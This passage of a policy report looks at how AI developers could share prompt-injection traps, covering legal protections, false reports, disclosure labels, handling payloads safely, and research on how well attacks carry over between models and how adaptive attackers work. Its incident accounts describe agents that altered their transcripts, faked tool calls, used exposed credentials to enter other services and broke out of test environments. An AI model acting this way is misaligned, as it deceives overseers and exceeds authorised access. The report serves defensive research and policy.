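| A seller's exaggerated but visible praise for a kettle | Probably not | It resembles ordinary advertising, and the Act excludes speech protected by the First Amendment |
| A prompt that breaks only a consumer product's terms of service | No | The definition of a threat excludes this |

Daniel told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but would still like Congress to update them. His example was distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model. For traps, an updated definition could state that an agent can be the target of deception and that its record of steps can be an indicator.

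### Antitrust limits and group discussions

Competitors that meet regularly to exchange information can attract antitrust investigations, because the same meetings could help them fix prices. Under the 2015 Act, companies don't break antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or helping each other, as long as the purpose is to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. The Act still doesn't permit competitors to fix prices, divide markets, organize boycotts, or exchange customer lists or plans for future competition.

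Developers could therefore share the kettle trap and help each other test a fix. They would take a much greater risk by agreeing to delay their next shopping agents until everyone had fixed the problem, or by discussing what to charge for the safer version. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms benefit from sharing partly because prices rise, which could make regulators wary.

The rule that shuts out non-contributors could also lead a small rival to claim a boycott if the largest developers set a quota it can't meet. The exchange should publish its entry conditions and give small companies a realistic way to qualify, such as testing other members' reports.

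Security chiefs might also want to discuss matters beyond indicators, such as why several companies missed the same trap or whether a supplier's tools are safe. For critical infrastructure, such conversations used to take place under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security dismantled in 2025. The department created a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in 2026.

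The filing that set up the new body, ANCHOR-CI, omits CIPAC's liability protections, the feature companies valued most. Those protections let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory risk, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must deal with the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Companies can still exchange indicators under the 2015 Act's protection while it is in force, so the omission mainly affects frank discussion of everything else.

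### The position in the European Union

EU law encourages companies to share but gives them less protection from legal claims than US law does. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires member states to let organisations voluntarily exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities, attack techniques and near misses. It has no equivalent of the US rule that courts must dismiss suits over sharing. It also lacks the US antitrust exemption, so competitors' exchanges must comply with ordinary EU competition law.

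Privacy law also applies more strictly to agent logs. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal basis for sharing personal data and should share no more than necessary. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, which helps justify sharing a malicious email but not the rest of the inbox. The simplest approach for an exchange with members on both sides of the Atlantic would be to apply the European privacy standard to every report. The shortened and replayed logs described above would meet much of that standard.

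### Lessons from confidential aviation reporting

In the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), on which SAFE is based, pilots report their mistakes to NASA. NASA can't penalise them, unlike their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to the database.

The pilot also gets limited immunity. Under the FAA's policy, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension. The policy doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

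TinyFish, which develops web agents, argues in its newsletter that SAFE has copied the reports without the conditions that make people willing to write them. It says ASRS has collected more than a million reports without breaching a reporter's identity. SAFE's draft, by contrast, provides no immunity and states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member had preserved to help others learn.

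TinyFish also says SAFE lacks an independent holder for the data. SAFE's planned governing body is meant to be neutral between vendors, but companies would govern it together, so it would be less independent of them than NASA is of pilots and airlines. SAFE could come closer to the aviation model by having a university or public research institute receive the reports and remove the names before members see them.

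ASRS protects pilots from FAA penalties but doesn't stop injured passengers from suing an airline, so SAFE's treatment of injured parties is closer to aviation practice than TinyFish's criticism suggests. The more important difference is that regulators could still punish a SAFE member for what it reports. Another difference is that pilots report as individuals, often about events that hurt nobody, while SAFE would ask companies to report incidents in which another organisation may already have suffered losses. Removing the reporting company's name would hide little from that organisation, which the company has to notify anyway.

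### The case against immunity

Legal protection might produce more reports, but it can also weaken the reasons to prevent incidents. Suppose a shopping agent's developer could add a purchase-approval step for £2 million and expects to pay £5 million in claims without it, so it has a clear reason to add the step. If the law cancelled all claims over incidents reported on time, the developer could save £2 million by leaving out the step and reporting incidents promptly.

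Broad immunity would also take away a customer's right to recover the money their agent spent on the warranty, even though other developers would benefit from the lesson. Lawsuits can bring out facts that companies wouldn't volunteer. AI companies disclosed some cases of agents breaking out of test environments only after outside researchers discovered them, so relying entirely on voluntary reports would be risky.

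Fear of lawsuits may partly explain this silence, as supporters of immunity could argue, but the lapses in the 2015 Act did little visible damage to existing sharing. The argument for protecting near misses is much stronger, because a near miss has no victim to compensate and a developer can easily keep it quiet.

A narrower rule would stop regulators and plaintiffs from using a company's report to an exchange as evidence, but they could still demand the original logs and question the people involved. The rule wouldn't protect deliberate harm or concealment, and the protection would end if the company failed to fix a problem it had reported. A developer that reported the kettle trap would still have to refund customers who had bought the warranty, but a regulator couldn't fine the developer based on its own report.

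## Protecting an exchange from false reports, leaks and hostile samples

An exchange can do harm even when developers contribute to it. A false report can get an innocent shop blocked, a leak can give criminals a working attack, and a hostile sample included in a warning can compromise the AI systems that read it.

### Harmless pages on a blocklist

A kettle seller could falsely report that a rival's page contains a trap for AI agents. If members' agents automatically block every address the exchange circulates, the rival loses customers who use those agents within minutes and may never learn why. The seller could also make the report true by posting a review with hidden instructions on the rival's page. A check of the page would then confirm the report, so the exchange should record who appears to have planted the instructions, contact the site's owner, and limit the listing to that review.

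Harmless sites also end up on blocklists by accident, as GitHub and Dropbox did in the threat feeds that Li and colleagues studied. Injection detectors make similar mistakes. Munirathinam ran most of prompt-shield's detectors together on 50 computer-generated business documents. The detectors caught 22 of the 30 documents that contained an injection but also flagged 2 of the 20 clean ones. An exchange that accepted every alert from detectors like these would list many harmless pages, because clean pages vastly outnumber those with injections.

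The evidence attached to a report may be false too. At least a fifth of the OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face showed interest in altering their own transcripts to hide what they had done, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. A few found a way to fake tool calls. A developer could submit a falsified log in good faith, so developers should also keep a separate record of tool calls that their agents can't edit.

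Attackers can also overwhelm reviewers with reworded copies of one trap. Bursts of reports from new members are a warning sign, as are repeated complaints about one company's competitors. A real campaign, like the one on ClawHub, also produces a burst, so the exchange shouldn't discard reports just because they arrive in one. The exchange can group similar reports before a person reads them and limit how many unconfirmed reports each member may have open.

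### Confirmation, expiry and appeals

The best protection against false reports is for somebody else to reproduce the attack before members block anything. The second check has to be independent of the first. Suppose two developers each wrongly flag 5 per cent of the clean pages they review. If they work separately, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag the same clean page in 0.25 per cent of cases. If the second developer copies the first one's verdict half the time, that rises to about 2.6 per cent:

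0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.026

ClawHub's rule of hiding any skill that three people have reported is weak for the same reason, since one person can control three accounts.

Waiting to confirm a report leaves agents exposed if the trap is real. A sensible compromise is for an agent to keep reading a page with one unconfirmed report against it, but to ask its user before paying or sending data. A false report would then inconvenience a shop without cutting it off from agents.

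The exchange can also keep a record of how many of each member's reports others have confirmed, and check reports from reliable members first. But an attacker can build a good record with easy, accurate reports and then use it to get one false report about an important target accepted, so the exchange should still check every report. It should also reserve some reviewing time for newcomers, or a five-person company with a genuine report could wait weeks.

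Signed entries make members answerable for what they submit. Munirathinam's feed has a single accountable publisher, because people who install open-source detectors can't verify where anonymous contributions come from. Having one publisher concentrates the risk in one signing key. If someone stole it, users would get the replacement only with a new version of the detector, and anyone slow to update would keep accepting forged rules.

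Listings also need expiry dates. Seven days might be reasonable for a page address, with a renewal if a new test still finds the trap. A description of a technique can stay listed much longer.

The owner of a listed site usually won't belong to the exchange, so the exchange needs a public page where owners can look up their site, see the reason for the listing and request a new test. The exchange also has to send any correction to everyone who received the original entry. A dishonest owner could remove a trap for the test and put it back afterwards. A few unannounced tests over the following weeks would make that harder, especially if they came from addresses the site didn't recognise.

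### Publishing or restricting the details

An accurate report can also do harm if attackers read it. One argument for publishing anyway is based on the history of open-source software. Chris Wright, the chief technology officer of Red Hat, argues that secrecy weakens security and that defenders who can't inspect open models may be unable to see what tools attackers have. Red Hat has an interest in this view because it sells open-source software and helped draft SAFE, but Linux's success gives the view some support.

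The comparison with Linux is weaker for traps, because engineers can permanently fix a published flaw in Linux, but nobody can fully fix an agent's tendency to obey planted text. A published payload may therefore stay useful to attackers for much longer. Publishing how a detector works can also help attackers, as it helped the one who knew prompt-shield's synonym table.

Still, an exchange can't expect a rule to stay secret after sending it to thousands of deployers. Munirathinam assumes that attackers can read a detector's code and settings but not what is particular to one installation, such as the secret markers its operator has planted or its record of earlier probes. An exchange should assume the same and encourage members to use several detectors. When Munirathinam adapted 20 attacks to evade a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style, that detector missed all 20, but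 the full set of detectors caught every one. This small test doesn't show how the full set would do against attacks designed to evade all of it, because these were aimed at only one detector.

#### The Traffic Light Protocol

Many security teams label sensitive information with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST released the current version, 2.0, in August 2022, according to *System for classifying sensitive information*. The sender chooses a label, and recipients need the sender's explicit permission to share the information more widely than the label allows. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* already included this rule in version 1.0. The table shows how the labels apply to the kettle record.

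| Label | Who may receive the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Named recipients only, such as the people at a meeting | Parts of a real user's log that an investigator needs |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation, where people need to know | The exact payload and the runnable test |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | The page address and the detection rule |
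| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | The technique, before the agreed publication date |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The technique and the test results, after publication |

If a report about the kettle trap is labelled AMBER, a model developer can warn the small shops that use its model, but AMBER+STRICT forbids this. A cautious sender might add "STRICT" without realising that it prevents the developer from warning most of the businesses at risk.

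GREEN has a similar problem. If the sender hasn't defined the community, *Traffic Light Protocol* tells recipients to assume it means the cybersecurity community. A web shop with no security staff could easily fall outside that group, so an exchange should state that its community includes anyone who deploys an agent.

The exchange also needs a rule for AI tools, because an engineer who pastes an AMBER report into another company's hosted model has arguably shared it with that company. Labels can't prevent this or any other leak, but the exchange can make leaks easier to trace by wording the most sensitive descriptions slightly differently for each member.

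#### Releasing a report in stages

Hugging Face's disclosure of the July attack on its systems is a good example of staged release. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, outlined the attack and the company's response. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed eleven days later with a technical timeline and examples of the attacker's commands. Hugging Face also released an accompanying replay of about 17,600 actions that showed the techniques as it had observed them, but it removed or disguised working credentials, the names of its machines and the indicators.

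Other defenders could learn the method from Hugging Face's account, but they couldn't search their own logs for the indicators it left out. Anyone else affected had to be warned privately. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and it committed to notifying the services' owners directly.

For the kettle trap, the exchange could send the page's address to members within an hour and the technique to developers and deployers within a few days. It could publish the technique once the main developers had made their agents ask before buying extras, or after 30 days if some hadn't. It may never need to publish the payload.

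Keeping a trap secret is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to defend against it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, and urges them to fix weaknesses before it closes. The same reasoning applies to a single trap. Secrecy gives defenders useful time if attackers don't already know about the trap, a developer is working on a fix with a set date, and the fix will protect people who never received the warning. As far as anyone knows, EchoLeak met all of these conditions, because Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own servers.

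When the trap is on a public page that other attackers can copy, or the large developers have already protected their own products, secrecy does nothing except delay small deployers in protecting themselves. It also does harm when deployers have to make the fix themselves. For example, the owners of software projects whose agents could leak keys through GitHub Actions needed to know which keys to remove. An exchange should therefore ask a member that wants to extend a restriction what it will do with the extra time.

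### Reports that attack their readers

A report of a prompt injection usually contains the injection itself. If an exchange uses an agent to sort incoming reports, an attacker can submit one written mainly to mislead that agent. The attacker might tell the agent to mark a malicious page as safe, or to include other members' confidential reports in its reply. Copilot was exposed to EchoLeak in the same way. Members' own agents face the same danger when they read the feed.

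Hugging Face's attackers got in through a similar weakness. They uploaded a malicious dataset, and the company's dataset-processing software ran code hidden in it. One of their two routes was a template in the dataset's configuration. An exchange that accepts runnable tests built from templates should expect similar attempts and open every submission on an isolated machine that it can wipe afterwards.

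#### Storing payloads as inert data

The exchange should keep each payload in a separate, encrypted file and put only its hash and a neutral description in the feed. Encoding the payload isn't enough, because many language models can decode common formats. The software that reads the feed should not have permission to open the payload files. Developers also need to keep samples out of ordinary project folders, where a coding agent might read one while working on another task.

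Someone still has to analyse the payload. A language model can do this fairly safely if it has no tools, no credentials and no access to other reports. Even if the payload manipulates the model, the worst the model can do directly is give a wrong answer. Replaying the attack does require tools, but they can be fake and connected to invented accounts.

The isolated model's wrong answer can still cause trouble if another agent reads it. If the model quotes the payload in a summary, an agent that reads the summary may follow the payload's instructions, and that agent may have tools. The isolated model should therefore fill in fields with fixed choices, such as the technique's number, the channel and the severity. An ordinary program can then reject any answer that isn't on the list.

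Some fields can't be limited to a fixed set of choices. A web address can contain an instruction, so ordinary software should match addresses without showing them to a model. Analysts will also want to comment in their own words, and the exchange can keep those comments in a field that only people see. Structured fields lose some detail, but most automated systems need only enough to decide whether to block a page or run a test.

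Munirathinam describes another safeguard, a checkpoint that examines tool output before it reaches the model. The checkpoint can block suspicious text, flag it, or put it in a structure that marks it as quoted material. Blocking would be useless for a feed of payloads, because the checkpoint should reject nearly every entry. Quoting is more practical, but a model may still follow instructions in quoted text. Munirathinam thinks the strongest protection available is to limit what an agent can do.

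An exchange can watch for signs that a hostile sample has successfully attacked the exchange's own systems. The clearest sign is an analysis model attempting to call a tool it doesn't have. Another is a verdict that changes when a reviewer removes one sentence from the report. The exchange can also submit harmless test injections to find weaknesses in how it handles samples before an attacker finds them.

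### When commercial models refused the evidence

Investigators may also find that a model capable of analysing an attack refuses to read it. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

The company first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. It had to submit large numbers of real attack commands and payloads, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Anthropic's Fable 5 was among the models the company tried, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

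Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left the company. It said the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

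ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 to work out afterwards what had happened. It reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the later investigations closely, had seen no evidence that open models provided significant defence in real time. Some accounts overstate the model's role. Wright writes that open-weight models drove the "actual mitigations and protections", and Hugging Face's head of machine learning told CNBC that the company had contained the attack very quickly using GLM-5.2. The episode is therefore good evidence that refusals can obstruct an investigation, but weak evidence that they let an attack continue.

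A model run locally needs the same isolation as any other, because one that readily accepts attack records may just as readily follow instructions inside them. Many small deployers lack the hardware or staff to run a large model. An exchange could run one for its members if they could remove private data from their logs before sending them.

### What trusted access would have to provide

Model developers have good reason not to relax their models' safeguards for anyone who claims to be a defender. In recent breaches, attackers tricked models by presenting their requests as legitimate defensive work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Trusted access programmes try to solve this by checking users' identities and relaxing the safeguards for those who pass.

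OpenAI had such a programme before the attack. It began in February and expanded in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the attack. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objected that defenders under attack need access "within hours or even minutes", quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

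In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its own programme. Its Defense Access tier covers incident investigation and malware analysis, and the company aims to answer applications within a few days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). That is too slow for a team that first hears of the programme during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the attacker moved through several internal systems over a single weekend.

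Defenders also need to know that their model access will work on real evidence. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on multistage attack tasks under Defense Access, safeguards interrupted 46 of 50 attempts. That is reasonable for a tier that doesn't permit simulated attacks. But an incident log can contain the same commands, and the test doesn't show whether safeguards would also interrupt a defender analyzing that log. Anthropic could find out by running the same test on logs from old incidents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns investigators not to assume that their tools will work on an attacker's real material. An exchange could test this every few months with each model its members rely on.

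Confidentiality may be the hardest condition to meet. An exchange's records contain other companies' secrets and perhaps their users' email, but Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. OpenAI warns that its most permissive models may come with limits for customers who want no data kept. Both policies are reasonable, since neither company can spot an impostor without seeing their work. Anthropic has planned an option that would let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control, which might suit an exchange.

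The exchange could also vouch for its members, so that a five-person company wouldn't have to prove its legitimacy to each model developer during an attack. Developers would take less risk if they let members use a model only to read evidence, without access to tools. An impostor could still learn from the model's explanations, but couldn't use the model to carry out the attack directly.

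## Turning shared reports into defences and measuring the effect

A report offers no protection until the developer who receives it changes something. Blocking one web page takes minutes, but the block may be useless within days. Redesigning an agent takes months and can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. How much effort a report deserves depends on whether the attack also works on other products and how quickly attackers change it.

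### What a receiver can do with a report

The table lists the main responses, roughly from fastest to most lasting. The delays are estimates for a developer that already has the staff and tools.

| Response | Likely delay | Main cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the page | Minutes to hours | Keeping the list up to date | Cuts off an innocent site if the report is wrong |
| Add a detection rule | Hours to days | Reviewing false alarms | Flags some harmless pages and may slow the agent down |
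| Add a regression test | Days | Building the test and running it repeatedly | Developers may tune the agent to pass the test |
| Train the model on variants | Weeks to months | Computing power and specialist staff | The model may start to refuse legitimate instructions |
| Remove a permission or require approval | Hours to weeks | Some engineering | The agent does less, or interrupts its user more |
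| Redesign the agent | Months | A lot of engineering | The agent may complete fewer ordinary tasks |

A developer needs only the page's address to block it. OpenAI's security chief said in October 2025 that the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly (Fortune, 2025). But the kettle seller can move the page the same day, so a block mainly gives the developer time to build a better defence.

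A developer should test a detection rule before letting it block anything. Suppose the developer's agents read 5 million pages a day and the rule wrongly flags 1 in 10,000. That makes 500 false alarms a day, which may be acceptable if the agent only asks its user a question, but not if the agent refuses to open the page.

A regression test reruns an old attack after every change to the agent to check that the attack still fails. It shows when a fix has stopped working, but it doesn't stop attacks itself. Running 1,000 shared traps 40 times each would take 40,000 runs for every new model version, so a developer could run a small sample each day and the full set before a release.

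#### Training on variants

Training a model on the one payload in a report probably does little good. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that models trained on small collections of attacks quickly overfit, meaning they learn to resist the patterns they have seen but remain vulnerable to others. The OpenAI team therefore trained a second model, also called GPT-Red, to write new attacks.

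In each round of training, a program picks a task and one place, such as a tool's response, where GPT-Red may insert an attack. GPT-Red drafts the attack, tries it on the defending model and revises it based on the result. It earns a reward if its final version works. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. If it didn't have to finish the task, it could learn to resist attacks by ignoring everything it reads. Both models learn from the outcome, so the attacks get harder as the defender improves.

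OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, and few other developers could afford that much computing power.

A shared report can give this kind of training a starting point. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company can imitate techniques it sees real attackers using and change its defences in response. In December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained browser agent and stronger safeguards after its automated attacker found a new class of injection. In one example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI doesn't say how long after finding these attacks it released the update.

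#### Permissions and redesign

Removing a permission can be almost as fast as blocking a page, and the protection lasts much longer. OpenAI advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, and designs its agents to ask before buying something or sending an email. An agent that has to ask before adding extras can't add a warranty to a kettle order without approval, whatever instructions the page contains. However, users who get too many requests may approve them without reading them.

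A redesign may work only against the kind of attack its designers had in mind. When Choi and colleagues tested leading agent defences, attacks that used planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time, while those that used false data succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time.

Receivers also can't assume that a recommended defence works. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but the safeguard had been directly assessed against that attack in only 278 (42 per cent). Even in those cases, strong protection was uncommon. Anyone who recommends a fix should therefore state whether they have tested it.

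### Whether attacks carry over between models

A developer gains little from a report about an attack that would not work on its own agent. The best evidence on this comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide it from the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

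The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others, using a slightly smaller set for four models that couldn't process images. The attacks worked 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most susceptible model, and 2.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5.

Attacks carried over much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25 to 64 per cent of the time on other vulnerable models.

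For comparison, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when the researchers reran them on the same model. An attack that breaks a robust model may therefore work on a rival's weaker model about as often as it works again on the original. The exact percentages are uncertain because 44 attacks is a small sample.

The competition's organisers gave each partner developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. Only the UK and US institutes received everything. Under this arrangement, a developer such as OpenAI wouldn't have received the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, although those attacks were the most likely to work on its own models. It would have received the attacks on Qwen3 VL, but those rarely work on robust models. The organisers had good reason to be careful with working attacks on commercial products, but an exchange could at least circulate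 descriptions of the techniques.

Dziemian and colleagues also offer to test models on the full set of attacks. A developer can thus learn whether its model is vulnerable without receiving the payloads. An exchange could do the same for members that it doesn't yet trust with working attacks.

The competition may overstate how well attacks carry over from one model to another. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, so some attacks may have been suited to several models from the start. Participants also saw the agent's conversation before writing an attack, which a criminal usually can't do.

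*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Attacks that worked on robust models again tended to work on weaker ones. Some attacks were templates in which an attacker only had to fill in the harmful task. One template worked in 45 to 58 per cent of the scenarios on three Gemini models and in 33 per cent on Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

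Models from the same developer also had similar weaknesses. A warning may therefore be most useful to other businesses whose agents use the same model, even if they have nothing else in common with the business that found the attack.

#### Newer models

Attacks developed on one model have also worked on others, including newer ones. Tool-poisoning attacks plant malicious text in the tools an agent uses, and *SEAL* (2026) reports that some developed on open models remained effective against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Attacks developed on Qwen worked well on Llama models, but those developed on Llama were less effective on Qwen. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), an attack using poisoned agent skills worked 79 to 97 per cent of the time on models other than the one used to refine it.

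Fixed payloads do much worse against some of the latest models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, and the fixed attack never succeeded, but attacker models trained on a different set of tasks did succeed. An exact payload may therefore mainly help developers of weaker models and deployers that still run older ones, while a description of the technique can help almost everyone.

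This makes the incentive problem worse, because the developer of the most robust model has the most useful attacks to share and gains the least from other developers' payloads.

### What adaptive attackers can do

An adaptive attack is revised against a known defence until it gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They used automated search, models trained by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero.

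Two of the defences change the agent's prompt, by marking some of the text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. Attacks from a standard test succeeded against these as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist known injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with the standard attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. Of the four separate detectors tested, PIGuard performed best, but attacks still got past it 71 per cent of the time.

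These tests were deliberately hard on the defences. The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and in the detector tests, their program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage few criminals have. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Newer models are harder to fool, but attackers have improved too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had eight teams of two AI agents work together to find attacks that would make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In each of 100 scenarios, each agent could test 20 attempts, for a total of up to 320. The agents could read each other's notes and see which attempts had come closest.

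The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

| Target | Attacked by Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
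| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked invulnerable until the researchers tested it against an equally capable attacker. A claim that a model resists prompt injection therefore means little without information about the attacker's strength and the number of attempts.

These figures don't show how often attacks would succeed against the finished products, because the researchers switched off Google's defences outside the Gemini models. They also chose mostly harmless actions as targets, so a model couldn't avoid the attack just by recognising that the action was dangerous. In a separate test on AgentDojo with all of Google's defences on, a different attacking model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with a limit of 25 attempts.

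Attackers also gain from sharing. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Gemini 4 Argon's attacks in 35 per cent of scenarios when the attacking agents had no list of known strategies and couldn't build one. It resisted in only 5 per cent when they could record each successful strategy for use in later scenarios. A list prepared in advance from attacks on an older model hardly helped Argon but did help a weaker attacker, so a leaked collection of old attacks may be most useful to less capable criminals.

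### Whether shared rules arrive too late

If attackers can get past a known defence this easily, a shared detection rule might be obsolete by the time anyone installs it. The usual reply is that most attackers don't bother to adapt, so old rules still catch most attacks.

The objection holds for a determined attacker, who can defeat a detector like Munirathinam's, which matches words, by learning how it works. The attackers in these studies could test their attempts on the target. Someone who plants a trap on a web page and waits for agents usually can't, but can often buy access to the same commercial agent, practise on it, and plant only the version that works.

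There is good evidence that people reuse attacks. Most injections in the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues were copies of a few dozen templates, and even skilled competitors reuse what works. The most widely used template in the study by Dziemian and colleagues accounted for 63 nearly identical attacks, all submitted by one person. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

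This evidence doesn't show that old rules catch the attacks that matter most. Few of the web templates looked criminal, and phrase searches miss unfamiliar wording, so a rule could catch most pranks and still miss an attack that steals money.

Developers could settle much of this from their own records by checking each harmful trap they confirmed over the last three months against the shared rules available the day before anyone first saw that trap. The objection is right if the rules would have caught almost none of the traps, but if they would have caught a third, sharing them is clearly worthwhile, because an automatic rule takes so little work to install. Developers should run this check separately for exact text, phrase patterns and technique-level rules, since exact text will probably do worst.

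Knowledge of old attacks can also help a model resist unfamiliar ones. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested a way of adjusting a model's internal activity to make it less likely to obey planted instructions. In one set of tasks, the adjustment cut the attacks' success rate from 34.6 to 21.2 per cent, and performance on ordinary tasks changed by less than two percentage points. When the researchers developed it on three families of attack and tested it on a fourth, it kept 70 to 75 per cent of its effect. This is encouraging, but the original effect was modest, and the fourth family wasn't designed to beat the adjustment.

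An exchange should therefore send out exact rules automatically, with expiry dates, and have its analysts spend most of their time on techniques.

### What a faster warning is worth

An illustrative example shows how speed and abstraction affect a warning's value. A developer finds a trap on day 0, and the same campaign reaches four other products on days 3, 5, 9 and 14. The attacker keeps changing the wording, so an exact rule's chance of matching halves every three days from the first sighting. On day t, the chance is:

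0.5^(t ÷ 3)

If the warning takes four days, it arrives too late for the product attacked on day 3. The expected number of attacks it stops is the sum of the chances for the other three:

0.31 + 0.13 + 0.04 = 0.48

If the warning takes one day, the rule also has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the attack on day 3, which raises the expected number of attacks stopped to 0.98. Sharing three days sooner roughly doubles the number of attacks the rule stops, but about three of the four still get through on average.

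A rule based on the technique lasts longer. Suppose its chance of matching starts at 100 per cent and halves only every 30 days.

| Day of attack | Exact rule, four-day delay | Exact rule, one-day delay | Technique rule, four-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| 14 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Expected attacks stopped | 0.48 | 0.98 | 2.4 |

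Even with a four-day delay, the technique rule stops more than twice as many attacks as the exact rule does with a one-day delay. But this optimistically assumes that the technique rule matches every version of the trap at the start. If it matched only 40 per cent of them, it would stop about 0.97 attacks, almost the same as the exact rule. A technique rule that took ten days to write would help only the last product and stop about 0.72 attacks.

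The exchange could send both rules, the exact rule after one day and the full-strength technique rule after four, which would stop about 2.9 attacks on average. The technique rule would probably cause more false alarms, though, which the example doesn't account for.

An exchange could replace the invented half-lives with measured ones by recording how often each rule matches later traps from the same campaign. It should also look for those traps in other ways, such as checking agents' behaviour. If it searched only with its own rules, it would never find the traps they missed, and the rules would seem to last longer than they do.

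### Measuring an exchange's effect

Four measures would be more useful to an exchange than counting its members or the indicators they send. Those counts are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether agents are any safer.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Does it need a control group? |
|---|---|---|
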